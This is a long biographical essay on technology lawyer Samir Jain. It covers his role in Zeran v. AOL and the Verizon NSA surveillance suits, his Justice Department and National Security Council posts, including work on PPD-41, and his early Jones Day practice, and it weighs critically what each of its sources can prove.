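# Samir Jain: career from Internet and national security law to vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology

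## Samir Jain's career in outline and the sources for it

Samir C. Jain is an American lawyer who works on technology policy in Washington. He is vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Before that he was a partner at two large law firms, WilmerHale and Jones Day, and served at the Justice Department and on the White House staff under President Obama. His early court work included *Zeran v. America Online*, a leading case on Section 230, the 1996 US law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post.

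| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| No year in his biographies | B.S. | Stanford University |
| No year in his biographies | J.D. | Harvard Law School |
| No years in his biographies | Partner | WilmerHale |
| 2014 to 2015 | Associate Deputy Attorney General | Justice Department |
| 2016 to 2017 | Senior Director for Cybersecurity Policy | National Security Council |
| From May 2017; still there in April 2019 | Partner | Jones Day |
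| From about January 2021 | Director of Policy | CDT |
| From some point between late November 2022 and 17 February 2023 | Vice President of Policy | CDT |

### Education, early practice and teaching

The fullest account of his early career is American University's *Samir Jain*, a biography from when he was CDT's director of policy. It lists a B.S. from Stanford, a J.D. from Harvard Law School and a partnership at WilmerHale, but gives no dates for them and no subject for the B.S. According to the biography, he started out as a communications lawyer at a firm it does not name, and his regulatory and court work ranged from electronic surveillance to net neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

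In a short interview in CDT's March 2021 newsletter, *Congress Can Create Stronger Privacy Protections at the U.S. Border* (2021), Jain said he had worked on technology policy, law and regulation for about 25 years. That puts the start of this work around 1996, the year Section 230 became law. The date is approximate because he gave a round number in a light-hearted staff profile, and he may have practised in other fields first. The "25 years" in his biographies is less useful for dating because the figure was not updated when his job changed. American University's biography gives it with his old CDT title, and *Samir Jain*, a speaker biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, gives it with his new one.

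He has also taught part-time as an adjunct professor at George Washington University Law School. He has served on the Education Advisory Board of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and been an affiliate of the Technology Policy Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank on foreign and security policy. American University lists all three roles without dates or any description of what he taught or did. The biography of him from AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, also lists seats on advisory boards at American University and at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection.

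### The government posts

The years of Jain's government service come from Gertz (2019), a news article that took them from his biography on the website of his law firm, Jones Day. The firm had little reason to get them wrong, but the dates give only years, so the second job may have followed the first directly or after a gap of several months.

The Deputy Attorney General is the second-ranking official at the Justice Department, and an Associate Deputy Attorney General is a senior adviser in that official's office. Jones Day (2025) gives some idea of the job's reach in an announcement about George Turner, who held a similar post years after Jain. The firm described Turner's post, associate deputy for national security, as the senior position on national security matters in the deputy's office, with oversight of many of the department's most significant enforcement and policy matters. Jones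 Day was promoting a new partner, so it had reason to present his old job as favorably as possible. Turner's title also named a portfolio, while Jain's biographies give only the general title. Still, the two men worked on similar subjects, as Gertz reports that Jain handled national security and computer fraud. Jain also took part in international negotiations, including those that produced China's agreement not to steal intellectual property by computer for commercial gain.

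Jain was Senior Director for Cybersecurity Policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign, defence and security policy across US agencies. According to Gertz, he led the team responsible for responding to cyber incidents and chaired an interagency group that reviewed proposed US cyber operations. He also worked on a campaign to win other countries' support for American proposals on how states should behave in cyberspace. PPD-41, the presidential directive on which agencies lead the response to a serious cyber incident, was issued in July 2016, during his time at the NSC.

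### Jones Day and the move to CDT

On 23 May 2017, Jones Day announced that it had hired Jain (Atkins, 2017, *Jones Day Hires Former White House Cybersecurity Official*). He had left the White House by then, but the announcement does not establish his first day at the firm. He was still there in April 2019, when Gertz reported that he had registered as a lobbyist for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. His biographies do not give the date he left Jones Day.

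Jain probably joined CDT in mid-January 2021. CDT's *Director of Policy, Center for Democracy and Technology* (2020) shows that on 6 November 2020 the organisation was advertising for someone to lead its policy work. In his staff interview, in the newsletter of 18 March 2021, he said he had "only been here two months". The file name of his portrait on the American University page includes the date 8 January 2021, which is consistent with this but weak evidence on its own.

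CDT was founded in 1994, according to *A Path Forward for Democracy* (2023), its annual report for 2022. It is an advocacy group that tries to get governments and companies to adopt its positions. According to the 2020 job advertisement, it works on legislation in the United States and the European Union, on agency rules and on industry standards, and it also uses lawsuits and coalitions. The director of policy reports to the chief executive and at that time managed about 20 policy and technical experts. In *Statement of Samir Jain* (2023), written for a Senate forum on artificial intelligence, Jain named user privacy as one of the group's main areas, in settings from commercial data practices to government surveillance.

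Jain's title changed from director of policy to vice president of policy two years into the job. CDT (2022) still called him director of policy in its newsletter of 21 October 2022, and again in one sent shortly before 29 November. The new title appears on the page for a 7 February 2023 event at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ITIF's *What Will It Take for Congress to Pass Bipartisan Privacy Legislation?* (2023). ITIF could have changed his title on the page after the event, so the firmer date is 17 February 2023, when CDT used the new title in its own newsletter, *Next Week at the Supreme Court* (2023).

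It is harder to tell whether Jain's work changed along with his title. *Samir Jain*, a biography from the International Institute of Communications, a membership body for the communications industry, matches American University's almost word for word, except that it gives his new title of vice president. The sentences about his duties are identical, so either the job stayed the same or nobody updated the description.

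### How the official biographies differ

Employers and hosts publish official biographies, usually based on text that the person or the employer supplied. The nearly identical pages at American University and the International Institute of Communications are a clear example. The same claim on five hosts' pages may therefore count as only one source.

One passage in Jain's American University biography can be traced to CDT's 2020 advertisement for the post. The advertisement was for a director who "shapes and executes CDT's policy agenda" and who would represent CDT before policymakers, regulatory agencies, civil society organisations and industry. In the biography, Jain's work includes "shaping and overseeing execution of CDT's policy agenda" and representing CDT before the same four audiences, in the same order, with the media added. The passage is therefore good evidence of what the post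 involves, but almost no evidence of how Jain has done the job.

The biographies do not conflict on the basic facts. American University's biography and IAPP's *Samir Jain*, a shorter text from his time at Jones Day, give the same two government titles and the same Jones Day partnership, but they differ in emphasis. The IAPP text opens with cybersecurity, data privacy and national security, then covers incident response, cybercrime, government investigations and international negotiations. These are services a corporate client might pay for, and they suit an audience of privacy professionals. The text omits WilmerHale, *Zeran* and his degrees.

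The CDT-era biographies emphasize other parts of the same career. American University features *Zeran* prominently and credits Jain with a lead role in litigating it. FOSI and AcademyHealth begin with his leadership of teams that advocate for human rights, free expression and democracy before turning to his government service. AcademyHealth says he worked in private practice at two international law firms but names neither. All of this is accurate, but someone who read only FOSI's biography would take Jain for a rights advocate with government experience, whereas the IAPP page would give the impression of a security lawyer.

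Some gaps in the sources make Jain's career harder to check. American University describes his work at the Justice Department and the NSC together, under the words "in those positions", so its page doesn't show which tasks belonged to which job. The Jones Day biography, as Gertz relays it, listed the two jobs' tasks separately. It also included the group that reviewed proposed American cyber operations, which American University leaves out. American University's page describes Jain's years at Jones Day only by types of work, such as data breach response, privacy compliance and investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

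Neither the American University biography nor the IAPP biography mentions Jain's work for Huawei. The IAPP biography may predate the registration he filed in March 2019, but American University's is certainly later. Lawyers' biographies often leave out clients, so the omission is no sign of concealment.

The largest claims in the biographies are about Jain's role in writing policy. American University calls him "a primary architect" of PPD-41 and credits him with a "key role" in the executive order that authorised sanctions for malicious cyber activity. FOSI and AcademyHealth say more broadly that he helped lead the development of national cybersecurity strategy. His posts make these claims plausible, since a senior director for cybersecurity policy would ordinarily work on a directive about cyber incidents. But the biographies can't confirm them, because the hosts had no independent knowledge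 of who drafted what.

### What each kind of record can prove

A biography is decent evidence of job titles and employers, because the employer knows the facts and a false entry would be easy to expose. It is weak evidence of how important someone's part in shared work was, because the person with the most to gain from a generous description usually helped to write it. Outside support would have to come from colleagues, documents of the time, or reporters who spoke to others involved. The presidential directive is good evidence of the policy the president adopted, but it can't show how much any one person contributed, because the president signs it whoever drafted it.

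A lobbying registration is narrower and more reliable. Lobbyists must file this notice with Congress, naming the client and the issues, so it shows that a person undertook to lobby for that client. It does not show that any particular meeting took place, that the lobbying had an effect, or what the lobbyist thinks of the client.

Congressional testimony comes closer to showing a person's own views. Jain's prepared statement to a House subcommittee in April 2024, *Testimony of Samir C. Jain* (2024), carries his name and title, and he took responsibility for it in public. But he gave it as CDT's representative, so it is primarily evidence of CDT's position. He probably shares many of CDT's positions, since he chose to work there, but he may not share all of them.

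Of the sources that carry Jain's name, court filings are the weakest guide to his own opinions. A lawyer's name on a brief shows that he represented the client in that case, but his duty is to make the client's arguments whether or not he agrees with them. When several lawyers sign, the signatures don't show who wrote which page or who set the strategy, so a claim that Jain had a "lead role" in *Zeran* needs more evidence than a list of counsel.

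Jain's name alone is not enough to tie an old filing to him, because other people share it. In his 2021 interview with CDT, he recalled that a stranger also named Samir Jain had written to say he did a double take on hearing the name on public radio. The middle initial on Jain's House testimony helps identify him, as do the law firm, the client and the subject of the case.

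## Court filings: Internet and surveillance cases at WilmerHale

Jain began as a communications lawyer. By January 1997 he was at Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering in Washington, and his name is on a brief the firm filed that month for America Online (AOL), an Internet service with millions of subscribers, in a suit by Kenneth Zeran of Seattle. The firm became WilmerHale in 2004, when it merged with Hale and Dorr of Boston. In 2007 Jain was one of its lawyers for the telephone company Verizon when customers accused Verizon of helping the National Security Agency (NSA) spy on their calls.

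### Zeran v. America Online

The Zeran case arose from a hoax. Wilkinson (1997) recounted it in *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. He drew the facts from Zeran's complaint, which the court had to accept as true because AOL had asked for judgment without a trial. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, but he could not change his number because he used it to run a business from home. He called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the posting but said that AOL's policy was not to post retractions.

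More advertisements appeared over the following days, and by 30 April Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. On 1 May an announcer at an Oklahoma City radio station read one of the messages on the air and urged listeners to call. Death threats followed, and the local police watched Zeran's house.

Zeran sued the radio station in January 1996 and AOL in April. He did not sue the person who wrote the messages, because nobody could find out who it was. Section 230 took effect between the two suits, on 8 February 1996. Its central sentence bars treating an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

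The case depended on the meaning of the word "publisher". In defamation law a publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a false statement even if it did not know the statement was there, while a distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. A federal court in New York had treated an online service as a distributor in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). Then a New York state court, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), treated another service as a publisher, partly because it screened its bulletin boards for offensive material. A company that screened its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them, and Congress wrote Section 230 in part to overturn that result.

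In America Online's *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (1997), which lists Jain among the company's lawyers, AOL argued that the statute covered Zeran's claim exactly because AOL provided an interactive computer service and someone else had written the messages. Zeran wanted to make AOL screen messages and retract false ones, which are a publisher's tasks. He had called his claim negligence, but AOL's lawyers replied that almost any defamation claim could be reworded that way. They also argued that services facing liability for their users' words would censor those words or close down, so Congress had chosen to pursue the people who wrote unlawful messages instead.

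The memorandum also described AOL as merely a distributor of someone else's information, which was close to what Zeran's lawyers wanted to establish. They argued in their opposing brief of 12 February 1997 that Section 230 protected services only from a publisher's liability and left the distributor's rule alone. They said AOL had known about the hoax since Zeran's first call, so it had to take reasonable steps to remove the messages and keep them from coming back. They also accused AOL of changing its position, saying it had accepted in an earlier brief, since withdrawn, that Section 230 confirmed the *Cubby* rule. They pointed out that whoever posted the messages had opened accounts with a false name, address and credit card number, and argued that if AOL owed nothing after notice, the victim of an untraceable poster would have no remedy.

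The district court ruled for AOL in March 1997, and on 12 November the three appeal judges unanimously agreed. Writing for them, Wilkinson rejected the distinction between distributors and publishers on which Zeran relied. He reasoned that defamation requires publication, and that the law counts both repeating a defamatory statement and failing to remove one as publication. A distributor is therefore a kind of publisher held to a more lenient standard. A service that receives a complaint must decide whether to leave the message up, edit it or withdraw it, which is a publisher's decision.

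If a complaint were enough to create liability, he reasoned, AOL would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgment about it. A print publisher might manage that, but a service with millions of postings could not. Because AOL could be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence speech they disliked just by complaining. Services would also have a reason to stop screening for bad material, since screening would only give them more knowledge to be sued over.

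Zeran also argued that courts should preserve ordinary state law unless Congress clearly displaces it. Wilkinson replied that Congress had clearly displaced it by using the word "publisher". Zeran then objected that the postings came before the statute. The court held that Section 230 still applied, because it governs the bringing of lawsuits and Zeran sued after it took effect.

### Jain's role in the case

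The counsel lists support a smaller role for Jain than the "lead role" in American University's biography. The appeal court's opinion lists Patrick Carome of Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering as the lawyer who argued for AOL, and lists Jain as "on brief" with John Payton of the same firm and Randall Boe, AOL's own lawyer. The January memorandum and the district court's opinion, Ellis (1997), in *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* both list four lawyers from the firm, with Jain last.

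Jain therefore worked on the case at both levels as part of a small team, which is more than a passing connection, and junior lawyers often draft much of a brief. But by his own later account he had been in technology law for only about a year, and Carome argued the case in court. ITIF later invited Carome to explain the history of Section 230 on its podcast and introduced him as the lawyer who had represented AOL. Calling Jain's part a "lead role" is generous unless it means only that he was one of several lawyers with substantial responsibility.

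Jain and Carome also wrote "Federal Immunity for Online Services: How It Works and Why It Is Good Policy", which, according to WilmerHale, came out in 1999 as part of a Libel Defense Resource Center project on cyberspace. Jain later contributed "The Non-Inevitable Breadth of the 'Zeran' Decision" to a collection of essays for the ruling's twentieth anniversary, listed by Goldman (2017) in *Commemorating the 20 Year Anniversary of Zeran v. AOL*. His essay's title suggests he thought the court could have ruled more narrowly.

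### Criticism and defence of the ruling

The main textual criticism came within months, in a March 1998 article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, now online as FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* (2008). Congress did not define "publisher", and the committee report on the final bill names only one decision that Congress meant to overturn, *Stratton Oakmont*. The judge in that case had expressly contrasted publishers with distributors. The article argues that Congress probably used the word in the same narrow sense and left distributors liable for defamation they knew about. The pairing of "publisher" with "speaker" supports this reading, since nobody would call a bookshop the speaker of the books it sells.

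The article also criticized the court's reasoning about Congress's purpose. A separate part of Section 230 already protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but the court had not discussed it. The article also said it was "simply insupportable" to claim that Congress had meant to promote unfettered speech in a law named the Communications Decency Act.

That last point is the weakest, because Section 230 contains its own findings and policy statements, including one in favor of an Internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and Wilkinson quoted them. The argument about the word "publisher" is much stronger, because the court relied on a technical definition from defamation law, while Congress had a recent case before it that used the term differently. But the critics' reading doesn't solve the practical problem, because anyone could still have put a service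 on notice with a complaint, and the service would have had an incentive to delete the material without investigating.

Jain, by then a partner, defended the immunity in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections for Online Intermediaries Under CDA § 230*, a February 2010 legal journal article he co-wrote with Carome and Coleman. They wrote that Congress had passed Section 230 to spare online services the "crushing burdens of litigation and liability" and to encourage them to police themselves. The article is better evidence of Jain's opinions than a brief, since the three state that the views are their own and not necessarily their clients', although they defended such companies for a living.

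The occasion was *Nemet Chevrolet v. ConsumerAffairs.com*, a December 2009 decision in which the Fourth Circuit made the immunity easier to use. A car dealer had sued a consumer complaints website over 20 postings. It claimed that the site had helped customers write them. It also claimed that the site had invented eight of them, on the grounds that the dealer could not match those eight to anyone in its records. The court dismissed the whole suit, although one judge would have let the claim about the eight proceed. After the decision, a plaintiff had to state from the start specific facts that made it plausible that the website had helped create the unlawful content.

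Carome and colleagues welcomed the decision because it would end such suits before the websites had spent much on them. They acknowledged that a service loses immunity for content it helps to create, as a roommate-matching website did when it made users answer multiple-choice questions that led to illegal statements. They did not discuss the difficulty the decision leaves for someone in the dealer's position, who may need the court's help to learn who wrote a posting.

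*Zeran* was the first federal appeals decision on Section 230, according to Techdirt's *New Ebook On Zeran v AOL, The Most Important Section 230 Case* (2020). Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017) found that every federal appeals court to consider the *Zeran* rule had applied it. Opposition has grown since then. In October 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas revived the distributor argument in a statement on *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a case the Supreme Court declined to hear. In August 2024, the Third Circuit in *Anderson v. TikTok* allowed claims over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to a ten-year-old, because it held that the recommendations were the company's own speech.

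The statute turned 30 in February 2026 and was still politically disputed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, credited it with the growth of countless websites and platforms but noted that some critics see it as a handout to big technology companies.

### The suits over NSA surveillance

The Verizon case was part of MDL 06-1791, a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the early stages of many similar federal suits. Beginning in 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco oversaw suits by customers of most of the large American telephone companies. The customers alleged that the companies had given the NSA access to the contents of their calls and to records of whom they called, when and for how long. President Bush's administration had acknowledged only a narrower program, in which the NSA intercepted international calls of people with known links to al Qaeda.

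Verizon's motion to dismiss (Verizon, 2007), filed on 30 April 2007, lists six WilmerHale lawyers, with Jain third, and three from another firm. Jain is also listed third on a scheduling request of 15 March, which John Rogovin signed for the firm. Jain's name appears with what looks like a California bar number, while Rogovin and others needed the court's special permission to take part. His licence may be one reason he was on the team.

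Verizon neither admitted nor denied helping the NSA. Its first argument was that the case could not go ahead without exposing state secrets. The government has a privilege to keep such evidence out of court, and Verizon argued that without this evidence it could not defend itself, because it could not tell the court which records were involved, what limits applied to their use or what the government had told it. In the scheduling request, Verizon (2007) had noted that AT&T did not make this point about its own defence in *Hepting*, the earlier suit against AT&T. Verizon also relied on *Totten v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about a Civil War spy, which bars suits that would reveal a secret intelligence relationship.

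The customers' main answers were already on file, because Walker had asked both sides whether his rulings in *Hepting* should apply to the other companies. He had refused in 2006 to dismiss that case on state-secrets grounds, but he did not let the plaintiffs demand evidence about a call-records program because its existence was too unclear. Cabraser, Himmelstein, Sobol and colleagues (2007) argued in *Class Plaintiffs' Consolidated Response to Order to Show Cause* that this program was no longer secret either. They wrote that nineteen members of Congress briefed by the NSA had acknowledged it, and that Verizon had tacitly admitted that MCI, a long-distance company it had recently bought, took part. They also argued that the wholesale violation of privacy laws could not be a state secret.

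Verizon replied that only the executive branch can give up the privilege, so it did not matter what members of Congress had revealed. Walker had doubted that the surveillance could have worked without a company as large as AT&T, and Verizon tried to distinguish itself by objecting that MCI was a "far smaller" long-distance carrier. The figures in the plaintiffs' filing only partly support that description. In 2003 AT&T took 30.0 percent of American long-distance revenue and MCI took 20.8 percent, although MCI's 13.0 percent share of the residential market was well under half of AT&T's.

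Verizon argued that the customers' claims about the contents of calls relied on the wrong statute. It said the 1968 wiretap law covered criminal investigations and only the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covered national security. The plaintiffs had alleged that computers searched calls in transit for suspicious words, but not that anyone listened to or recorded their own calls. In Verizon's view, such a search did not acquire a call's contents until the computer picked out the call for a person to examine. Verizon also argued that if FISA did forbid the surveillance, the court would have to decide whether Congress could limit the president's powers in that way, and that the court could not decide this without secret evidence about the threat from al Qaeda.

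The dispute over call records was harder for Verizon, because the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids telephone companies from giving customers' records to the government, with listed exceptions. Verizon argued that the act dealt with law enforcement and that courts should not read a statute to restrict the president's power to defend the country unless Congress plainly says so. The 1986 act has no such language for records, though FISA does for the interception of calls. Verizon added that it would be absurd if a company could hand over records to help catch fraudulent telemarketers but not to stop an attack.

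The act's national security section lets the FBI demand records in counterintelligence cases. One could infer that Congress had considered intelligence gathering and set a procedure for it. In response, Verizon cited a 1986 Senate report stating that the new power left existing voluntary arrangements in place. The report supports Verizon's position, but it concerned FBI requests in particular cases, while the plaintiffs alleged bulk access by another agency.

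As a fallback, Verizon argued that when Congress authorised force in September 2001 against those behind the 11 September attacks, it also authorised gathering intelligence about them. Verizon also argued that giving information to the government was speech and petitioning, both of which the First Amendment protects.

In *Zeran*, WilmerHale told the court that the plaintiff's remedy was against the poster and the radio station. In the Verizon brief, it complained that the customers had sued the company rather than the government. The firm was arguing for a client in both cases, so the filings don't show what Jain thought about telephone companies handing over records. His view is of some interest because CDT later worked on government surveillance under him.

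Congress changed the law before the courts had settled these questions. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required judges to dismiss a suit against a telephone company if the attorney general certified any of several grounds, including that the company had not helped or that it had been assured in writing that the program was lawful and authorised by the president. On 3 June 2009 Walker upheld the immunity and dismissed the customers' claims against the companies.

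Jain's name is on a different order, issued the same day as the immunity ruling. *In Re: National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (Walker, 2009) dealt with suits the federal government had brought to stop officials in five states from investigating the companies. It listed "Samir Chandra Jain" of WilmerHale among counsel for the defendants. The customers appealed the immunity ruling, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

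## Directives and lobbying disclosures: the Justice Department, the White House and Jones Day

Jain left private practice for the Justice Department in 2014, five years after Judge Walker dismissed the customers' claims against Verizon and the other telephone companies. Most of the evidence for his part in executive orders and directives from his time in government comes from his official biographies, whereas his 2019 registration as a lobbyist for Huawei is a filing he made himself.

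### Cybercrime law, sanctions and the talks with China

Jones Day's client newsletter, *Global Privacy & Cybersecurity Update Vol. 14* (2017), profiled Jain as a new partner. According to the profile, while at the Justice Department he helped develop proposals to modernise cybercrime laws and represented the department in White House meetings on cybersecurity. In January 2015, the Obama administration sent Congress a package of such proposals that would have given courts more power to shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The profile does not mention that package, but the timing is consistent with his having worked on it.

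According to American University's biography, he had a larger role and "coordinated development" of cybercrime and privacy legislation and encryption policy. That sentence covers both of his government jobs, so Jones Day's "helped develop" is the safer description of his work at the Justice Department.

He also supervised the evaluation of telecommunications licence applications for "significant national security risks", according to his Jones Day biography, quoted in Fordham (2019), a news report on his lobbying. American University does not mention this duty. The Justice Department and other agencies review such applications when a company with foreign owners wants to carry traffic to and from the United States. One concern is that a foreign government could use the company to intercept calls or data. The work suited a former communications lawyer and later became relevant to the argument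 over Huawei.

American University says Jain played a "key role" in Executive Order 13694, the sanctions order President Obama signed on 1 April 2015. The order declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, which allowed the president to use a 1977 law on economic sanctions. Under the order, the Treasury Secretary can put a person or company on a sanctions list after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The conduct must come at least in substantial part from outside the United States and pose a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. It must also involve one of several listed harms, such as damaging the computers behind critical infrastructure, seriously disrupting a network, or stealing trade secrets or personal data for gain. The Treasury Secretary can also list a foreign company that knowingly uses trade secrets someone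 else stole by computer.

Sanctions freeze the target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. The government can impose them without a criminal conviction, which is useful against hackers whose own governments will not extradite them. But a hacker with no American assets and no need for American customers loses little. Sanctions are a greater threat to a company that sells abroad and wants to profit from stolen designs.

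Jain was at the Justice Department when the president signed the order. The department probably helped write it, since the Attorney General had a part in it. Jain could plausibly have contributed, though how much is unclear. Jones Day's 2017 profile does not mention the order.

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for reasons of state. The Washington Free Beacon's *Senior Obama Cyber Official Lobbying for China*, the fullest early report on Jain's lobbying, cited the theft of 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, as an example of Chinese hacking. Those records included sensitive details about people with security clearances. They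 would be valuable to an intelligence service but of little use to a manufacturer, so a theft of that kind would not have broken the agreement.

The same report said that China had broken the agreement in other ways. It quoted Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the National Security Agency, who had told a conference that the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement". Joyce also said that their behavior had eroded over the previous year. Jain's Jones Day biography says he represented the Justice Department in the negotiations, but it does not say that he led them.

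### The National Security Council post

Jain's incident response team at the NSC also oversaw cyber operations, according to Jones Day. He directed the evaluation of bills, including proposals to reform the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 law at issue in the Verizon case. The interagency group he chaired, which reviewed proposed US cyber operations, mattered because agencies' interests can conflict. Disabling a foreign server, for example, may cut off an intelligence agency that has been collecting information from it. Gertz did not say whether the group could block an operation or only give advice.

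Andrew Grotto, later a researcher at Stanford University, was also a senior director for cyber policy at the NSC from late 2015 to May 2017, according to Lawfare's *Andrew J. Grotto*, so his time there overlapped with Jain's. The NSC's cybersecurity staff had more than one post at this level. FedScoop's *U.S. CISO Grant Schneider gets second role* reported in 2017 that Schneider, a federal cybersecurity official, was taking one of several recently vacated senior director positions, with a portfolio called "homeland".

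Grotto's official biography, CISAC's *Andrew Grotto*, lists the defence of banks, power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and the security of federal networks. Jain's biographies focus more on US cyber operations and relations with other countries. Most likely, Grotto dealt mainly with defence at home while Jain dealt with operations and foreign governments.

Jain and Grotto seem to have shared some subjects. Grotto's biography also lists "cyber incident response policy and incident management", which is close to the main task Jones Day attributes to Jain, and both men worked on privacy law. Either they split incident response or each description slightly overstates his role. In either case, Jain was not the only senior director working on the subject when the White House issued its directive on cyber incidents.

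### How PPD-41 works

President Obama approved PPD-41 on 26 July 2016. According to the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), existing policies could handle most cyber incidents, but a few were serious enough to require much closer coordination between agencies. The directive sets principles for responding to every incident, including that the first agency to learn of one must quickly tell the others concerned. Its coordination procedures apply only to "significant" incidents, those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

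Officials decide which incidents qualify by using a scale from 0 to 5, which the administration released on the same day. Level 0 is for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event. Level 5 is for an emergency that poses an imminent threat to critical infrastructure on a wide scale, the stability of the government or people's lives. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), an incident at level 3 or above is significant and triggers the directive's procedures. Because the scale measures possible harm to the country rather than the skill of the attack, a crude attack on a regional power grid could rank above a sophisticated one on a single shop. Officials may have to choose a level before they know who the attacker is or how far the damage has spread.

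Breaches of federal networks are also subject to a second test. If an agency must classify a breach as a "major incident" under a 2014 law on federal information security, the breach automatically counts as significant under PPD-41, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

The directive then divides the government's work among three lead agencies:

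| Work | Lead agency | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force | Investigating, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting further attacks |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity center | Helping victims to fix weaknesses and limit damage, and finding others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat center | Collecting intelligence, analysing trends and finding gaps in what the government knows |

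The government usually leaves it to a hacked company to keep its business running, restore its systems and deal with its customers. A hacked federal agency leads its own recovery.

For each significant incident, the lead agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. They bring in the agencies that oversee the affected industry and, where needed, state governments, foreign partners and private companies. The group plans the response, shares intelligence among its members and keeps their public statements consistent. It must dissolve once the incident no longer needs the powers or resources of more than one federal agency. A review of its work is due within 30 days.

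The Cyber Response Group, a standing body at the NSC, handles policy questions. It settles disputes that the coordination group cannot resolve and sends options to more senior officials. The annex makes the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator its chair. The coordinator ranked above the senior directors, so this was not the group that Jain chaired.

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 41* reported that some critics said the directive did not settle who was in charge during an attack and gave companies no single point of contact. This is a fair description, since the directive gives each agency authority over its own part of the work and tells them to coordinate. A single commander might decide faster, but the FBI and Homeland Security have different legal powers and can have different goals. For instance, investigators may want to watch an intruder for a while,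 but the people repairing the network may want the intruder out at once.

The directive's annex makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for handling attacks on the Defense Department's own networks and includes the department in the Cyber Response Group, although the Congressional Research Service also wrote that the directive did not mention the department. A narrower criticism holds, because the military leads none of the three kinds of work when the victim is a civilian agency or a private company.

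In December 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, which gave them access to the systems of customers who installed the updates. The NSC invoked PPD-41 and created a coordination group, according to PubKGroup's *NSC Invokes 2016 Directive to Respond to SolarWinds Hack*. The victims included the Commerce, Treasury and State departments, the National Institutes of Health and parts of the Defense Department. With so many agencies affected, no single one could have handled the response under its own authority.

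The FBI led the investigation, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency helped the victims find and remove the intruders, and the Director of National Intelligence's office coordinated the intelligence. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, supported them, although the directive had not made it a lead agency. In January 2021 the group announced that the hackers were probably Russian. Under the annex, each department could decide when to restart its systems, but only after receiving a joint written recommendation from the White House budget office and the lead agencies. The Secretary of Defense was responsible for the Defense Department's own network.

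Almost four years after Jain left the White House, the directive proved useful to the Trump administration, which had no part in writing it.

### Whether Jain was a "primary architect"

American University's description of Jain's part in PPD-41 has no independent support in the official documents or the 2019 news coverage. The fact sheet names no author, and the annex assigns duties to offices, not named people. The 2019 articles about his lobbying described his White House work, mostly from his Jones Day biography, but did not mention the directive. The firm's June 2017 profile of him, published less than a year after Obama approved the directive, did not mention it either. A cybersecurity practice would have had good reason to advertise that its new partner was a main author of the government's incident response policy, though a short profile has to leave things out.

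Some indirect evidence supports the claim. Jain's job included incident response when the directive appeared. Grotto's biography describes him as "the principal architect" of President Trump's 2017 executive order on cybersecurity and credits him with a key role in Obama's 2016 action plan, but does not mention PPD-41. If Grotto had led the drafting, he would probably have listed it too.

Jain very probably worked on PPD-41 and may well have been one of its main authors, but the only source for the word "primary" is his own side's account. That description warrants caution because he joined the NSC in 2016, at most seven months before the president approved the directive, which drew on years of earlier incidents. He may have contributed from the Justice Department before that.

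### Jones Day and the Huawei registration

At Jones Day, Jain advised companies in communications, energy, health care and other industries on preparing for and responding to cyberattacks. He also dealt with law enforcement and regulators on their behalf and defended them in government investigations. According to Jones Day, his work also covered newer products, including self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and Internet-connected household devices. His government experience was a selling point because a company that has just been hacked needs to know which agency to call and what the agency will do with the information.

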